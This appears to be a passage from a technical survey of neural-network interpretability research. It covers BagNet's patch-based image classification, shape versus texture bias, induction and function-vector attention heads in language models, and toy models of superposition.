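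BagNet's score is also additive. If hiding a bicycle's front wheel lowers the score by 2, and hiding the back wheel also lowers it by 2, then hiding both must lower it by 4, as long as the wheels are more than one patch width apart. A network whose score depends on at least one wheel being visible might lose nothing when either wheel is hidden and a great deal when both are. Brendel and Bethge divided images into a grid, replaced a quarter of the squares with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together, and calculated how well the sum of the separate effects correlated with the joint effect. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted, but interactions were stronger in the deeper, more accurate networks. Correlation is a lenient measure of additivity, because it would also be perfect if the joint effect were always twice the sum.

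Plots of each network's accuracy on every ImageNet class against BagNet-33's show that the networks did worst on largely the same classes. This is weak evidence that they use the same strategy, because some classes are probably difficult for any classifier, such as those that look alike.

Finally, they used BagNet's patch scores to choose which parts of an image to hide from the other networks. They masked 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about an eighth of the image, and measured the probability each network still gave to its leading class. For comparison, they also chose squares using four standard methods that calculate each pixel's importance from the tested network itself.

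| Tested network | Remaining probability, squares chosen by BagNet-17 | Remaining probability, best of the four standard methods |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

BagNet located the regions important to the network under test better than methods with full access to that network. All the networks evidently depended on many of the same regions, but they may have combined them differently, since a network that checks the position of an eye relative to an ear would also do worse if the eye were removed from the image.

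VGG-16 behaved most like BagNet throughout. The deeper networks were more robust to masking and had stronger interactions between distant regions, which suggests that they used spatial relationships across larger areas of the image. Brendel and Bethge concluded that many ImageNet networks follow "at least in part" a strategy similar to BagNet's. In their abstract, they suggest that deep networks improved on earlier bag-of-features classifiers mostly through better fine-tuning rather than a qualitatively different strategy.

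### A strategy that suffices and a strategy in use

BagNet's accuracy shows that small patches contain enough information to classify most ImageNet photographs. Concluding that ordinary networks rely on small patches also requires assuming that training settles on the simplest strategy that works. Geirhos and colleagues posed this assumption about convolutional neural networks (CNNs) as a question: "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" An unrestricted network might learn more because it can also use larger features, which may be easier to learn or more reliable. The 15-point gap in first-guess accuracy is large enough that these features could contribute substantially.

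Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tested whether the arrangement of patch features contributes to classification. They trained networks restricted to small patches, froze the weights, and trained a second network that could combine the resulting features from across the whole image. If classification only required collecting local evidence, the second network should add little, and shuffling the positions of the features should not hurt performance. Shuffling features avoids the false edges created by cutting up the image itself.

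The results depended on the images. For hand-drawn sketches, which have no surface texture, the second network improved accuracy a lot, and shuffling the features at test time had a very strong effect. For photographs of animals, both effects were weak. ImageNet fell in between. With 11-pixel patches, some of its classes kept 91 per cent of their score after shuffling and others only 5 per cent. Zebras, brain coral and rapeseed fields were among the least affected, and water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts among the most.

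The idea that deep classifiers count patches therefore works fairly well for zebras but poorly for locomotives. Even for sketches, though, enlarging the patches beyond 47 pixels, or about 4 per cent of the image, helped little, and Farahat and colleagues found no sign that the networks captured an object's global shape. Their two-stage networks mainly show what convolutional networks can learn to use, but a separate comparison of internal representations gives some evidence about ordinary networks. The smaller a restricted network's patches were, the less its representations resembled those of a network that saw the whole image, and the difference was greater for classes sensitive to shuffling.

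### Texture bias

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or by texture. They made 1,280 images with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, using an algorithm that transfers the style of one picture to another. Ten people and four networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The networks ranged from 17.2 per cent for VGG-16 to 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1 per cent. Researchers still use this ratio, for instance in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025).

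Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the design of the networks or the training data caused the bias towards texture. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and then trained and tested networks on the repainted images. BagNet-9 reached a top-5 accuracy of 10.0 per cent and BagNet-33 reached 48.9 per cent, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0 per cent. The ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81 per cent. An unrestricted network can therefore learn a different strategy when small patches are not enough, which fits the idea that it relies on local cues in normal photographs because they work there.

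But a network could rely entirely on small patches and still make little use of texture, because the shape of a beak or an eye fits into one of BagNet's patches.

### Re-examining the texture result

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the mixed images favoured the texture answer. The supposed texture often included outlines and parts of objects. It also covered the background, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

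Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting images into a grid and shuffling the tiles. The table shows each network's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on the original images. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network. ViT is a vision transformer, which applies attention to image patches, and CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match images with text.

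| | Texture smoothed | 3×3 tiles shuffled | 6×6 tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93 | 95 | 65 |
| ViT | 92 | 93 | 64 |
| CLIP | 95 | 96 | 76 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance considerably. The result is evidence against a dominant role for texture, but not against patch counting, because shuffling the tiles would also destroy nearly all the patches that BagNet-33 uses. Each tile in the 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2 per cent of the possible 33-pixel patches lie entirely within one tile. The cuts also create artificial edges, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A ResNet-50 had classified most of their test images with high confidence.

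Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to measuring shape bias as a ratio, because a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they recognised on average only 4 per cent of the shapes and 21 per cent of the textures in the mixed images. Their new test uses separate images for shape and texture, and scores each network by how high it ranks the right class. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, the texture preference of ResNet-50 was 0.77 in the old test and 0.49 in the new one. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of vision transformers trained on very large collections of images, preferred shape.

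The new test measures how well a network can use each cue alone, whereas the old one measured which cue the network follows when they conflict. A network could use both cues equally well on their own and still follow texture when they conflict, so the two results are compatible. Like BagNet's accuracy, the new scores show which information a network can use, but not how much it uses each kind in an ordinary photograph.

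### Rearranging the parts of an object

Doshi and colleagues tested more directly whether networks use the arrangement of parts, with pictures that work like anagrams. An image generator produced 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one order and another, such as an elephant, in a different order. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so counting the pieces can't distinguish them. A network scored a point only if it chose the right category, out of nine, for both pictures. Random guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts.

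The three BagNets scored between 1.4 and 5.5 per cent, so patterns along the seams between pieces are not enough to solve the task. ResNet-50 did better, at 16.7 per cent, but still failed on most pairs. A vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs scored 23.6 per cent, and SigLIP, a transformer of similar size trained to match images with text, scored 77.8 per cent. The two transformers' first guesses on ImageNet were almost equally accurate, at 76.4 and 75.0 per cent. Two networks can therefore classify ordinary photographs about equally well and differ greatly in how much they use the arrangement of parts.

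Training on repainted images greatly increased shape bias but made little or no difference to the anagram score. A network can evidently learn to ignore texture without learning how the parts of an object fit together.

Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in the middle layers of a DINOv2 model that had scored 61.1 per cent. Its score dropped sharply when they limited attention to pieces of the image at most one or two steps away, but barely changed when they blocked attention to those neighbours and allowed only more distant connections. Limiting attention to nearby pieces had less effect on the ImageNet-trained transformer with the low anagram score. Averaging separate patch scores is therefore a poor model of how DINOv2 solves the anagrams, which are artificial paintings designed so that classifying them requires using the arrangement of their parts. The experiment does not measure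 how much DINOv2 needs distant connections for ordinary photographs, where a few local details may be enough.

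## Two-layer transformers and learning from context in large language models

The transformers without MLP layers that Elhage and colleagues studied can do little except move information from one position to another, which is almost the opposite of BagNet's inability to combine distant parts of a photograph. The two-layer versions contain a mechanism for repeating earlier text. Researchers have since found attention heads that behave the same way in much larger language models, where they can disable these heads and observe the effect. In-context learning is a model's improvement at a task from examples or text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers disagree about how much of it these heads explain.

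### One layer and the path expansion

The matrix W_E converts tokens into vectors, and the matrix W_U converts vectors into scores for the next token. With no layers in between, the model is the product W_U W_E, the table of token pairs described in the opening section.

One layer of attention heads adds information from other positions. If x_j stands for the token at position j, the vector at position i becomes

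W_E x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W^h_OV W_E x_j

Here A^h_ij is the share of its attention that head h gives to position j, and W^h_OV is the linear transformation it applies to the vector it moves. Multiplying everything by W_U gives the scores for the next token:

W_U W_E x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W^h_OV W_E) x_j

Elhage and colleagues call this the path expansion because each term corresponds to one route through the network from an input token to the output scores. The term for the direct route is again a table of token pairs. Every other route passes through one head, and the matrix in brackets is a table of how the head's attention to each token changes the score of each possible next token.

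A second table determines where the head attends. For each position j up to the current one, the head computes the number

x_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W^h_QK W_E) x_j

It then exponentiates these numbers and divides by their total to get the attention weights. The equations leave out information about position, which a few heads use to attend to the current or the previous token. If the attention weights were fixed, the scores would be a linear function of the input tokens.

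Together, the two tables of a head describe patterns of the form "A … B C". When the current token is B, the head attends to an earlier A and raises the score of C. For example, if "Israel" appears earlier and the current token is "K", a one-layer model raises the score of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset". Most heads mainly copy, which means they raise the score of whatever token they attend to. By one numerical test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model tended to do this. Some copying heads handle words that can be split into tokens in more than one way. The name "Ralph" is a single token after a space, but becomes "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. At "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the score of "alph".

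The tables also explain an odd kind of error. One table links A to B and the other links A to C, so a single head cannot make its choice of C depend on B. If it raises the scores for "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise those for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' weights.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say that understanding the one-layer model is like understanding a huge linear regression or a large database. The algorithm is clear, but it contains far too much for anyone to hold in their head. Lillicrap and Kording made the same complaint about complete descriptions of networks.

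### Two layers and induction heads

In a two-layer transformer, second-layer heads receive vectors that include the first layer's output, so a first-layer head can change what a second-layer head moves or where it attends. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed in detail, the most prominent interaction involved a first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token and added information about that token to the vector at each position. Several second-layer heads then chose where to attend based on this information.

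They did this by comparing the records with the current token. For such a head, the attention score between the current position i and an earlier position j includes the term

x_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W^prev_OV W_E) x_(j−1)

where W^prev_OV belongs to the previous-token head. If the matrix in brackets has its large entries where a token meets itself, the score is high wherever the token before position j is the same as the current token. The second-layer head then attends to the position just after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the score of the token it finds there. Elhage and colleagues named this an induction head. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely after the next A.

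Take the text "Ada Quill met Ben. Ada", with a marker at the start, as in their models. Suppose that a match contributes 6 to the attention score and that all other scores are zero. At the second "Ada", the attention of the induction head is as follows:

| Position | Token | Record of the token before | Attention score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | none | 0 | 0.002 |
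| 1 | Ada | start marker | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | Quill | Ada | 6 | 0.985 |
| 3 | met | Quill | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | Ben | met | 0 | 0.002 |
| 5 | . | Ben | 0 | 0.002 |
| 6 | Ada | . | 0 | 0.002 |

The head copies almost only "Quill". If "Quill" comes next, the record at position 3 matches and the head raises the score of "met", so it can repeat the whole passage this way. When the current token has not occurred before, real induction heads attend to the start marker and contribute very little.

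A one-layer model cannot do this, because nothing in its vector for "Quill" shows that "Ada" came before it. Such a model could raise the score of "Quill" after "Ada" only if those tokens had often appeared together in its training text. The induction head does not rely on such statistics, so it also works on names that were not in the training text.

Elhage and colleagues used this difference as a test. They gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which is unlike ordinary text, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. They also checked the weights and found that the matching and copying matrices had the numerical properties the explanation requires. Looking only at the attention of the second-layer heads would have missed half of the mechanism, because the head that records the previous token is in the first layer.

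The reference network is slightly more complicated than first described. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a programming error in the measurement behind one of their diagrams. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Induction heads in larger models

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights and make it much harder to multiply out the paths of a large model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one and raise the score of the token it attends to.

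Olsson and colleagues proposed that such heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. Literal copying could not do that, so their hypothesis includes a looser form, in which the head matches tokens that are only similar and raises the scores of tokens similar to the one that followed the match. If a text contains an English sentence and the beginning of its French translation, a head could match the current French word to its English counterpart, attend to the next English word and raise the score of its French equivalent. The researchers found examples of heads that copied random sequences and also behaved this way in translation. The known mechanism could in principle be adapted to this looser matching, but they could not prove that the heads work this way in general.

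One measure of in-context learning is how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more context to draw on, and the size of the drop indicates how much it gains from that context.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, most of this gain appeared abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period, when the training loss also showed a bump. When the researchers changed the architecture in ways that affected whether and when induction heads could form, the gain from context shifted accordingly. They also switched off individual heads in small trained models, and removing the induction heads greatly reduced the gain.

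The evidence therefore depends on the size of the model, as their own summary shows:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is mainly that they form when in-context learning improves, and that trends continue smoothly from small models to large ones. Anything else a model learns in the same short period would be correlated with the gain from context in the same way. Olsson and colleagues described their case as circumstantial and warned of possible confounds.

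### Function-vector heads

"In-context learning" also commonly refers to few-shot learning, a meaning that became popular with GPT-3. The prompt contains several worked examples of a task, and the model has to apply the same rule to a new item. For example, after "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", it should produce "small". This answer does not appear in the prompt, so a head that only copies earlier tokens cannot produce it.

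Two research groups independently found a mechanism that could. They averaged the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts for the same task, and obtained a vector that makes the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples. This is a function vector. (A different proposal, that attention layers fit a rule to the examples by gradient descent, comes from a reference network built by hand.)

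Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They gave every attention head two scores.

The induction score is the share of attention that the head gives to the right position in a random sequence of 50 tokens followed by its repetition. The function-vector score comes from activation patching. For each task, the researchers calculated the head's average output over prompts with ten correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the rule, and replaced the head's output with its average from the correct prompts. The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer:

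S(a) = f(shuffled prompt, with a set to its task average)[y] − f(shuffled prompt)[y]

Here a is the head's output, and f(…)[y] is the probability the model gives to the right answer y. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, this is denoising, which tests sufficiency but not necessity.

As a further check, Yin and Steinhardt added up the average outputs of the 2 per cent of heads with the highest function-vector scores and inserted the sum a third of the way through the network. This recovered most of the accuracy lost through shuffling in most of the models, though not in Pythia 2.8B.

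Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score did not overlap. In the other five, they shared 5 to 15 per cent, which in a model with 1,024 heads is one to three heads out of about 20. Function-vector heads also tend to be in slightly later layers. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and the top induction heads rank about as high by function-vector score. Disabling many heads of one kind therefore disables some of the other kind.

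### Ablation with exclusion

To find out which heads the models need, Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of all heads, replacing each ablated head's output with its average. They used 26 tasks to identify the function-vector heads and 19 others to measure accuracy.

They first removed the heads with the highest scores. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random heads. The curves for function-vector and induction heads converged as more heads were removed, as expected if the two sets increasingly contained the same heads.

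They then repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion. When they ablated induction heads, they spared any that were also among the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, and vice versa. The effect of ablating induction heads nearly disappeared, and in models with more than a billion parameters, ablating them was about as harmful as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still caused a large drop in performance. Most of the damage from ablating induction heads in the initial experiment had evidently come from heads that scored highly on both measures. The results were similar when the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero or replaced them with the output of another head.

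In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, but the difference between them grew with model size. This is a serious problem for using small transformers to explain large ones. Large models contain induction heads, and the two-layer model may correctly describe how they work, but their importance for few-shot learning in a small model is a poor guide to their importance in a large one. Yin and Steinhardt consider the result evidence against strong versions of universality.

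The reason for the trend is unclear. Yin and Steinhardt found no clear trend in the scores of function-vector heads as model size increased, and Llama 2, one of the two largest models, had unusually low scores. The scores should rise with size if these heads simply became stronger in larger models.

### Why two measures gave opposite answers

Yin and Steinhardt also measured how the same ablations affected the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. On this measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference was smaller in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head did not have much more effect than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that few-shot accuracy and the drop in loss measure different things, and that this explains most of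 their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, show how the measures differ. They repeated the ablations with exclusion on models of up to 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern. They also measured the increase in loss at each position in the text. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount. Removing induction heads raised it less early in the text, but the increase grew with position.

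A subtraction hides damage that is the same everywhere. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a drop of 0.4:

| Ablation | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Raises the loss by 0.3 everywhere | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Raises the loss by 0.1 early and 0.2 late | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

Only the last ablation affects in-context learning by the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, although the one above it makes the predictions worse at both positions. The ordinary 3-billion-parameter model in the new study resembles this example. Its function-vector heads remained more important than its induction heads even for predicting later tokens, but removing induction heads reduced the drop in loss more. Measuring this drop can identify the heads that make predictions improve over the course of a text, but not the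 heads that matter most for the predictions themselves or for learning a task from examples.

### How the heads develop in training

The two kinds of head are also connected in how they develop. Yin and Steinhardt examined the seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, then improved gradually until the end of training.

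Many function-vector heads began as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were similar to those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell while their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that makes the more effective function-vector mechanism easier to learn. If so, Olsson and colleagues could be right that induction heads start in-context learning, even if larger models later depend on something else. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, which this idea does not explain. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores may fall because they attend to more varied positions. In that case, function-vector heads with low induction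 scores should matter less, but removing them did substantial damage. Neither explanation has been tested directly. They propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

### Sequences that require copying

Some tasks still depend heavily on induction heads. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences from a few random tokens arranged in several fixed orders. With the orders abc, bca and cba, for example, c is sometimes followed by a and sometimes by b. A simple induction head would attend to both, so the model also has to identify the current order.

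Three Qwen2.5 models learned to predict such sequences from the context alone. When the researchers set the outputs of all induction heads to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

The result is compatible with the findings on few-shot learning. In these sequences the next token has always occurred before, so attending to the right earlier position is enough to solve the task. However, Saanum and colleagues did not exclude heads with high function-vector scores from ablation, so their experiment separates the two mechanisms less strictly than ablation with exclusion does.

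They also found that the induction heads in these models are more elaborate than those of the two-layer transformer. Heads in earlier layers attended to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Some heads in later layers gradually came to attend only to those from the right order, relying on other heads that gather information about the preceding tokens. One of these other heads was in effect a previous-token head. When the researchers disabled it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right order. This error differs from the one expected in the two-layer model, where the induction head needs a similar-looking previous-token head to find such tokens at all.

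The researchers also tried ordinary sentences. One prompt pairs San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then returns to the Alamo and ends with "San". A late induction head attended more to "Antonio", while an early one attended about equally to both names. This agrees with the findings on random tokens, but measuring attention does not show that the model needs the head to complete the sentence.

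### Training data and architecture

How much a model relies on its induction heads also depends on its training. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of three sizes, some on ordinary text and others on ordinary text mixed with copying exercises. Each exercise was a random sequence of 20 tokens, written twice. The exercises were frequent at first and gradually disappeared. Sabry and Belz used the same amount of computation to train all models of the same size.

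The exercises produced more induction activity in the two smaller sizes, and it appeared in earlier layers. They did not consistently improve few-shot learning, and on a set of simple rule-following tasks the largest model did best when it had trained on ordinary text alone. Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads from each layer, which in models of this size means about one head per layer. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on the rule-following tasks:

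| Parameters | Ordinary text, induction heads removed | Ordinary text, random heads removed | With exercises, induction heads removed | With exercises, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

Models trained on ordinary text lost more accuracy, so they depended more on a few induction heads. The exercises may have created several heads that could replace one another. The figures are noisy, since removing random heads raised accuracy by 17 per cent in one case. Sabry and Belz also did not exclude function-vector heads, so part of the loss may come from heads that do both jobs, as in the initial experiment by Yin and Steinhardt. Even so, the comparison shows that finding strong induction heads in a model is not evidence that the model needs them.

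The effect of removing induction heads also depends on the architecture. Kapl and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 36 layers on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer. Another started with four layers and grew by copying blocks of layers, which then continued to train separately. The last applied a block of eight layers twice. Removing a large enough share of the induction heads reduced both few-shot performance and the drop in loss more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. In all three versions, removing function-vector heads still hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did.

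## A small model of how networks store more features than they have neurons

The two-layer transformer has no MLP layers, so it cannot help explain what the neurons in a language model do. Many of these neurons seem to have no single meaning. One might respond to both Korean text and academic citations. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. The paper demonstrates superposition in a network small enough to plot every weight. This network gives researchers a hypothesis about how larger networks arrange their features, but unlike the two-layer transformer, it doesn't contain a circuit they could look for in a language model.

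### The network and its data

The network receives a list x of n feature values, compresses it into a shorter list h of m numbers, and tries to restore the original:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ of W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. The network reconstructs feature i by taking the dot product of h with Wᵢ, adding the constant bᵢ and applying the rectifier. The matrix WᵀW contains the dot products of all pairs of directions. Its diagonal entries show how strongly the network stores each feature, and its off-diagonal entries show how much each pair of features overlaps.

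Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature and summed over the examples:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In the artificial data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Elhage and colleagues chose these data to reflect three assumptions about real features: most are absent from most inputs, there are more of them than neurons, and some matter more than others. Because they generated the features themselves, they had an exact list of what the hidden layer was supposed to store, which nobody has for a language model.

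### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, two features share one hidden number, with W = [1, −1]. Without constants, h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| x₁ | x₂ | h | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If only one of the two features is active, the network restores it exactly. If both are active, they cancel partly, or completely if they are equal. If each is active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 0.25 per cent.

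The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the benefit of overlap for two features that are each either 0 or 1. If each is active with probability p, a network that stores only the first feature has an average squared error of p. A network that stores both in opposite directions has an error of 2p², because it gets both wrong when they are active together. When p is 5 per cent, these errors are 0.05 and 0.005. Overlapping is better whenever p is below one half.

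The scheme depends on the rectifier. Shi and colleagues show that no linear readout of h can account for more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. At p = 0.05, a readout with the rectifier accounts for about 95 per cent.

To explain the difference, Elhage and colleagues adapted the analysis of linear networks by Saxe and colleagues. Without the rectifier, the loss behaves like

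Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ_(i≠j) Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features. The second grows with any overlap, positive or negative, and it makes storing more features than dimensions a bad bargain for a linear network. With the rectifier, and with one feature active at a value of 1, the second sum becomes

Σ_(i≠j) Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

Negative overlaps now cause no error, because the rectifier turns the resulting negative outputs into zero. A negative constant bⱼ can also remove the error from a small positive overlap.

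### From dropping features to overlapping them

The calculation for two features extends to the case where the first has importance 1 and the second has a smaller importance I. Dropping the second feature gives a loss of Ip, and overlapping the two gives a loss of (1 + I)p², so overlapping is better when p < I/(1 + I). This threshold is 50 per cent for equally important features, but about 9 per cent when the second feature is one tenth as important as the first. As p falls below the threshold, the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1.

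Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance and found similarly sharp boundaries. They compare the jump to a phase change in physics, like water freezing. In a slightly larger example, with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, the network went through several arrangements as the features became rarer:

| Share of inputs on which a feature is zero | What the network stores |
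|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | The four most important features, as two opposite pairs |
| 90% | All five features, as a pentagon |

In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so they overlap positively. With directions of length 1, a feature with value 1 gives each of its neighbours an output of 0.31. The network can remove this error by making the directions longer and subtracting a constant. With a squared length of 1.45 and b = −0.45, a single feature with value 1 produces an output of 1 for itself and zero for all the others. But a feature with value 0.5 now produces only 0.28, so the correction makes weaker signals less accurate.

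For networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. Two opposite features get half a dimension each. The measured values clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair and 2/5 for a pentagon. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how to place electrons on a sphere as far apart as possible. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this neat geometry was at least partly specific to their small model, but they were more confident that superposition would occur in larger networks.

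### Comparison with neurons in larger networks

The hidden layer of the first model has no neurons in the usual sense because, as in a deep linear network, it can be rotated without changing the outputs. In a second version, Elhage and colleagues applied a rectifier to the hidden layer as well. Some hidden neurons then represented a single feature and others several, and the mixed neurons became more common as the features became rarer.

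Larger networks show the same mixture. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers. The small model would explain this if later layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. Elhage and colleagues also report that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. If that layer distinguishes between meanings of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German, its features would be very rare.

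These comparisons are weak tests because researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons. Such neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features whose directions are at right angles in a layer of two neurons. If the directions lie at 45° to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't overlap and a linear readout can recover them perfectly.

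Superposition should also make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network fail. With superposition, each output depends slightly on many unrelated features, so an attacker can alter it by changing all of them a little. In the small model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that superposition causes adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain these examples without it.

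### Superposition and the width of language models

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore used a modified version of the small model to make a numerical prediction about language models. They gave the features different frequencies and controlled the amount of superposition by changing how training penalised the lengths of the directions.

When the network stored only the most frequent features, its loss came from the ones it dropped, and how fast the loss fell as the network widened depended on how the frequencies were distributed. When it stored all the features, the loss came from their overlaps. If many directions are spread well in m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m. The loss should therefore halve whenever the width doubles, and in the simulations it did for a wide range of frequency distributions.

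Liu and colleagues tested this on four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix W_U as its direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of ± 0.04 in the exponent. Doubling the width m therefore cut that part by about 47 per cent, close to the predicted half.

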